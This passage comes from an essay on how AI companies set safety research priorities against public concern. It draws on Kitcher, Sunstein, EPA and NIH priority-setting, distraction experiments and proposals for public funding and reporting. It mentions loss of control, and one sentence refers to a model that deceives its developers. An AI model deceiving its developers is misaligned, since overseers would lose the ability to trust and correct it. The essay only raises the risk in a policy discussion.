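| Biological weapons | The harm would be severe and irreversible | Whether companies keep testing where no law requires it |
| Loss of control | The founders and their staff have long considered it the main danger | Whether companies with a different history give it as much attention |

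The theory that companies study loss of control because they believe it is a serious risk will become harder to test. Regulators now expect large developers to address that risk, so a company with no interest in existential risk may soon publish the same tests as Anthropic. To separate belief from legal pressure, researchers could compare what companies published before 2025 with what they publish now, or look at countries that have no such rules.

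For most of the other harms, the companies hold the missing evidence. The most useful record would be a list of tests and studies that staff proposed and managers turned down, with the reasons. Courts may obtain some of this evidence before researchers do, because the people suing OpenAI can ask for internal documents.

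## Whether public concern should set research priorities

Explaining why AI companies study some harms and not others doesn't settle whether they should change their priorities. Either the public or the companies may be worried about the wrong things. Philosophers and risk researchers have argued for decades about how much public concern should influence research, and two US agencies provide evidence of what happens in practice.

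### The case for following public concern

One reason to listen to the public is that it bears the risk. A pensioner can lose her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice even if she has never used a chatbot, and democracies usually give people some say over dangers that others impose on them. But everyone is also exposed to the risk of catastrophe, so this argument supports giving the public a say in research without favouring research on fraud over research on loss of control.

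People also notice things that scientists miss. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials told hill farmers in Cumbria that a ban on selling contaminated sheep would last about three weeks, but some restrictions lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne later described how the scientists had relied on data from clay soils, while radioactive caesium kept getting into the grass on the farmers' peaty land. The scientists made little use of the farmers' detailed knowledge of their land and flocks.

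AI has similar cases. Teachers were more likely than others to tell Anthropic's interviewer that they had seen people lose thinking skills, a loss that no test of a single chatbot reply would reveal. A concern rating conveys hardly any of this knowledge, because it records that somebody chose "very concerned" but not what she saw. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to interview teachers, fraud victims and call-centre workers, but a weaker reason to rank research by poll results.

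Private companies also lack a mandate to choose research priorities for everyone else. Silva and Oduro point out that companies design their safety frameworks internally rather than through democratic deliberation. A company could reply that it is spending its own money, and that carmakers study brakes without a public vote. But governments set standards for brakes, and in AI they have partly copied the companies' own lists of risks.

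### Kitcher's well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher looked for a way to give the public a say without handing research over to opinion polls. He calls science "well-ordered" when it pursues the questions that ideal citizens would choose after an informed discussion. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* sets out the steps:

1. People with different preferences learn the facts, listen to each other and revise what they want.
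2. They decide which problems matter and how much weight each deserves.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research would deliver the results.
4. A disinterested arbitrator draws up possible research agendas.
5. The citizens vote for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes.

American Scientist explains Kitcher's terms for the alternatives. Under "external elitism", scientists and their funders decide together what to research, which is roughly how an AI company works. Under "vulgar democracy", the majority decides, which risks "a tyranny of the ignorant". An example would be funding whatever the public rates as its top concern.

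Nobody knows what Kitcher's ideal citizens would decide. They have to represent every point of view, including those of people not yet born, and choose among all possible projects. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) argues that this makes their verdict unknowable, so it can't serve as a standard for real research. Kitcher himself thought that imitating their discussion with a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people deliberate imperfectly and at great cost. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren, 2013) questions whether he has given good enough reasons to accept the ideal.

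The ideal can still help with easy cases. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we can recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. Informed citizens would presumably want research on a harm that the public fears, experts take seriously and few researchers study. AI-aided deception nearly fits that description. Kitcher's citizens also speak for future generations, so they would be unlikely to abandon research on catastrophes just because few people worry about them today.

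None of the AI polls comes close to this kind of deliberation. Even in Clearer Thinking's study, where people read about each harm before rating it, they worked alone and didn't have to defend their ratings.

### Sunstein and his critics on public fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against letting fear guide policy. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work, he argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it and often ignore how likely it is. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. Officials who follow such feelings will spend too much on vivid, unlikely dangers. Sunstein wants them to weigh costs and benefits with expert help and to respond to people's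 values but not their mistakes.

Public attention also follows the news. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) show in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through both the first global AI summit and the 2023 statement by scientists and company heads on extinction risk. Searches rose in late August 2025, when the media covered Adam Raine's suicide. They acknowledge that search data are volatile, but this volatility is part of the problem, because research can take years and a company that followed the headlines would keep dropping projects halfway.

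In a 2006 reply to Sunstein in the *Harvard Law Review*, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues argued that people's fears express views about how society should work. Someone who cares about equality may fear a technology that makes a few firms rich, while someone who values individual freedom may be more afraid of the regulator. If officials treat these fears as miscalculations, experts end up deciding political questions as if they were scientific ones. Slovic had written earlier that ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts because they consider more than the number of deaths.

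Sunstein answered that culture often affects what people believe about facts, and that a false belief about how many people a technology kills doesn't become a value just because a group shares it.

Both sides are partly right, and the public should have more say over how bad a harm is than over how likely it is. Data can refute a forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment within five years. But economists have no special authority on whether losing a job to a machine is worse than losing it to an ordinary recession, because that is a question of values.

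Sunstein's argument also applies only partly to the public's priorities on AI. He objects mainly to fear of vivid, unlikely dangers, while the public's leading worries include false information and fraud, which already happen. A sceptic could use the same argument against the companies' focus on catastrophe. The companies would answer that they aren't neglecting probability, since even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a lot of research.

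### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has an extra $10 million for research. It can study fraud, which people fear, or an AI-caused catastrophe, which few people worry about. The numbers in this example are invented.

Over ten years, fraud is certain to cost $50 billion. The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion but has only a 1% chance of happening, so its expected cost is $100 billion. For either harm, each doubling of research spending prevents 4% of the expected cost. The benefit of the extra money is then:

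expected cost × share prevented per doubling × log₂(1 + extra spending ÷ existing spending)

The last term is how many times the money doubles a field's funding. An extra $10 million doubles the funding of a field that has $10 million, but adds only 2% to that of a field that has $500 million.

| Assumptions | Benefit of fraud research | Benefit of catastrophe research |
|---|---|---|
| Existing spending is $10 million on fraud and $500 million on the catastrophe | $2,000 million | $114 million |
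| Same spending, but the catastrophe has a 20% chance | $2,000 million | $2,286 million |
| Existing spending is $100 million on each, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance | $275 million | $550 million |
| As in the row above, but each doubling prevents only 1% of the catastrophe's cost | $275 million | $138 million |

In the first row, fraud research does about 17 times as much good as catastrophe research, although the catastrophe has twice the expected cost. Changing any one of the probability, the existing effort or the tractability (how much good more research would do) can reverse this result.

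The formula can include public values, though it doesn't include fear. If people think a dollar stolen from a pensioner is three times as bad as a dollar lost in the catastrophe, the benefit of fraud research in the third row rises to $825 million, and fraud research ranks higher.

Two common arguments leave out parts of the formula. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once we are all extinct, other issues cease to matter. His argument addresses severity but leaves out probability, tractability and how many people already work on the problem. The argument that fraud deserves more research because it is happening now is also incomplete, because it addresses only probability.

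For real harms, existing effort should be the easiest of the four quantities to find out, because the companies know how many people they employ, but they don't publish the number.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's "Unfinished Business"

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once compared its priorities with its experts' judgement and with opinion polls. In 1986, its head asked about 75 senior managers and specialists to compare the risks of 31 environmental problems. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in February 1987.

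Morgenstern (1987), who ran the EPA office behind the study, explains its method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Four groups each ranked the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as damage to materials. They had far less data than they had hoped for and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

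The table compares some of their findings with polls from 1984 to 1986, as published in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987).

| Problem | Public's rank out of 15 | EPA experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low (hazardous waste sites) |
| Water pollution | 2 | Low for health, high for ecosystems and welfare (surface water) |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High to medium overall |
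| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health |
| Global warming | 15 | Low for health, high for ecosystems and welfare |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' rankings. Leslie Roberts reported in Science in 1990 that the agency spent several billion dollars on waste cleanup in 1987, compared with several million on indoor air pollution and climate change.

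Global warming is the most striking example of a severe risk that the public neglected. People polled ranked it last, while the EPA's staff already considered it serious, so an agency that followed the polls would have started on it very late. The polls also fit the idea that people worry more about risks in the news. Chemical plant accidents ranked third in the years around the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people.

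But the study doesn't prove that the experts' priorities were right. They rated the risks that remained under existing controls, so industrial water pollution looked small partly because the government had spent so much on controlling it. They also ignored what it would cost to reduce each risk. Morgenstern still suspected that money should move towards serious problems that got little attention, because the first steps on a problem tend to do the most good, which the worked example also assumes.

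The experts also deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, qualities that Slovic says the public cares about. Frederick Allen, a member of the EPA's team, wrote in EPA Journal that hazardous waste was a very serious danger in some places but affected few people nationally. The public seems to have understood this. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste a most serious problem, but only 16% thought it was near enough to threaten their own health. Americans now answer questions about AI and jobs in a similar way. People can reasonably want the government to protect an unlucky minority, even if that minority adds little to a national total.

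In 1990, a committee of 45 outside experts largely agreed with the EPA's staff. It added habitat destruction and species extinction to the list of serious risks, though its health group refused to rank the problems. The agency could still change little. Roberts reported an official's estimate that only 5% of the budget was flexible, because laws and fixed costs took up the rest. AI companies have more freedom, since no law sets how they divide their research budgets.

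GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, recommended that the EPA try to shift money towards greater risks and educate the public about them. The second recommendation would be harder to apply to AI. A company that teaches people which of its product's dangers to worry about has a conflict of interest, so a public body or university would be a better teacher.

### Medical research funding and disease burden

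The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US, provides a more precise comparison. Researchers measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life years, which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they live in poor health.

*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compared burden and funding for 46 diseases. Burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Burden explained almost no variation beyond what past funding explained, and diseases whose burden had grown since 2008 did not generally receive larger funding increases.

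Based on their figures, the NIH spent about $7,300 on HIV/AIDS research in 2019 for each year of healthy life that Americans lost to the disease. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, it spent about $22.

*The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found an even weaker relationship across 26 diseases, leaving out HIV/AIDS because it distorted the results. In 2019, each of five measures of burden explained only about 1–5% of the variation in funding. The two results are compatible because Ballreich and colleagues included more diseases and used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very large budgets.

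A mismatch between public concern and research priorities isn't always a mistake. The share of the US disease burden due to HIV/AIDS fell by 40% between 2008 and 2019, partly because of treatments that came out of earlier research. HIV research also helped scientists develop treatments for hepatitis C. A funder that matched money only to disease burden would cut funding for research that succeeded. Similarly, if AI-aided biological attacks remain rare, that could mean the danger was exaggerated or that safeguards worked.

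Neither team measured public worry, so these studies can't show whether the NIH follows it. They provide better evidence of inertia in funding. Ballreich and colleagues suggest that scientists who have spent their careers on a disease press for its funding to continue, and that patient groups also have some influence. AI companies could develop similar inertia, because a company that has hired a large interpretability team will find it easier to give that team another project than to start a group on deskilling.

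Alzheimer's disease and other dementias are the exception to the inertia. Their funding rose from $530 million to $2.4 billion after Congress made them a priority. Carter and Gevorkian criticise the decision because Alzheimer's share of the disease burden had hardly changed, though Congress could have been preparing for an ageing population. They also report that some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to barely related grant applications. If AI companies promised to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on the public's top worries, some alignment researchers would probably do the same, adding mentions of worries such as scams to barely related papers.

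Health researchers also have tools that AI researchers lack. Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025) describes a team that used language models to match articles to diseases with 95% accuracy, compared with 67% for older methods. A similar tool could sort AI papers by harm. But AI researchers have no accepted unit for comparing a year of loneliness with a stolen pension or a 1% chance of a catastrophe, so they couldn't compare the share of papers on each harm with its relative size.

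### Do the two kinds of harm compete?

The argument about priorities matters most if attention to catastrophes takes attention away from everyday harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that complained that it does, and urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of existential risk makes people less worried about AI's everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Some people read five news headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

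The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group still rated as more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests they had run. It did not replicate in the third experiment, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

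The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines immediately affect people's opinions, but they can't show the effect of years of coverage. Participants also never had to trade one worry against another in their ratings, as a research director with a fixed budget has to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether existential risk crowds out other subjects in funding, expertise and regulation.

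Other evidence on research output is mixed. At the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, ethics kept its share of papers while safety's share rose to match it. Accepted papers nearly tripled, from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, so safety research seems to have grown alongside ethics research without displacing it. Inside the companies, Strauss and colleagues found that attention to bias declined while work on alignment and testing grew. Competition between these topics could explain the shift, but so could the political climate.

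When a budget grows slowly, it is harder to fund a new priority without taking money from others. NIH funding for the diseases that Ballreich and colleagues studied rose by about $2.2 billion after inflation between 2008 and 2019, and about $1.9 billion of that went to Alzheimer's and other dementias. Funding for the other diseases combined rose by less than 2%. This doesn't prove that other patients lost out, because the extra money might never have existed without the campaign for Alzheimer's research. AI companies have grown much faster than the NIH. A company whose budget doubles every year or two can add a team on fraud without cutting the alignment team's budget, although the two teams may still compete for computing power and senior staff.

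### Everyday worries as support for wider regulation

Efforts to protect jobs and children from AI and efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe might help each other. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners who want protection from catastrophic AI should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

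To test this, they showed 18 messages to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last of six themes overall and fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, who were the most receptive to it.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They suggest governments could then use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy.

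The message test supports only the first half of this argument. It measured which messages people found compelling, but not whether they went on to sign a petition or write to a politician. It also used only three messages per theme, a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall at shallow measures such as parental controls. Part of OpenAI's response to the chatbot deaths was similarly narrow. The company added a test for emotional reliance, which is useful but does nothing to control a model that deceives its developers.

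Honesty is also a problem. A campaigner who talks about jobs to get rules on superintelligence may lose interest in jobs once the rules pass. The argument works best for measures that serve both purposes, such as independent audits that cover fraud as well as weapons.

### Attempts to bring the public in

AI companies have asked the public for advice, but mostly about how chatbots should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model on it. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed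 about as well on other tests. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude models.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It then formed a "collective alignment" team. In August 2025, the company published a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world judged how its models should respond to difficult requests. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some of the passages they disagreed with.

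These exercises affected real documents, so they were more than publicity. But neither company asked participants which harms its researchers should study or how to divide a budget. The format is also better suited to harms that appear in a conversation. People can vote on whether a chatbot should give medical advice, but a vote on chatbot rules doesn't determine whether a company studies unemployment. Both companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

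Medicine has a model that comes closer to Kitcher's ideal. Since 2004, the James Lind Alliance in Britain has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. Funders can use the list but don't have to. An AI company could do the same with fraud victims, teachers, parents and its own scientists. The main difficulty would be loss of control over AI, which has no victims yet who could join the panel. Someone would have to speak for the people it might harm, as Kitcher's citizens have to do for people who are absent.

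### Funding, access and reporting

Consulting the public changes little if nobody outside the companies can do the research or check it. Public funding, access to usage data and compulsory reporting would each help with different harms.

#### Public funding

Governments can pay for research that companies have little reason to do, for instance on deskilling or on whether AI companies are becoming too powerful. In 2024, the British government announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. That is a small sum by AI companies' standards, but studies of people usually need much less computing power than work on large models.

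Public funding also distorts research priorities. The EPA's budget followed laws that reflected public fears, and the NIH's mostly followed its own past budgets. Shifrin's *Not by Risk Alone* describes proposals from the same period to allocate research funding by the "worst first" principle, which replaces political bargaining with a ranking of risks. That principle suits cleanup better than research, because a funder may learn more from studying a harm of unknown size, such as emotional reliance, than from another study of a harm already known to be serious.

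#### Access to usage data

More funding won't let outside researchers see what happens in private conversations. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers structured access to records of how deployed systems behave. Commercial tools already collect such records in fairly standard forms, which makes access more feasible than it used to be. Companies often require academic partners to get approval before publishing. Strauss and colleagues also point out that even Anthropic's own Clio studies left out the many people who reached Claude through another business's product rather than Anthropic's app.

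Access to chat logs would help researchers most with emotional reliance and fraud, where the evidence is spread over many conversations. It would help less with research on jobs, because an employer's decision not to hire doesn't appear in a chat log. The main objection is privacy, which is one of the public's leading worries. A law could allow access only to vetted researchers working in a secure setting. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines.

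#### Compulsory reporting

Drug companies, carmakers and airlines have to disclose safety information and undergo independent tests. Strauss and colleagues say AI development has no equivalent. California has begun to require disclosure about one everyday harm through SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

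That figure shows how easily a reporting rule can measure the wrong thing. More referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at detecting it. GAO criticised the EPA for similarly counting activities, such as issuing regulations, instead of measuring whether the environment had improved. For AI fraud, the equivalent mistake would be to count banned accounts instead of victims' losses.

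Fear of lawsuits could also discourage companies from looking for harms they would have to report. Strauss and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that share data. This would help, but the protection should be narrow, because the lawsuits over chatbot deaths were one of the few pressures that coincided with a visible change in testing.

The least burdensome useful rule would require companies to report how many people work on each harm and how much computing power they use. These reports would reveal no private conversations, and they would show how much effort each harm already receives, which any sensible comparison of priorities needs. Companies would have some freedom in how they classified staff, so an auditor would have to check a sample of the classifications.

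Companies could also widen their safety frameworks without waiting for a law. Silva and Oduro found two companies that already have. NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.
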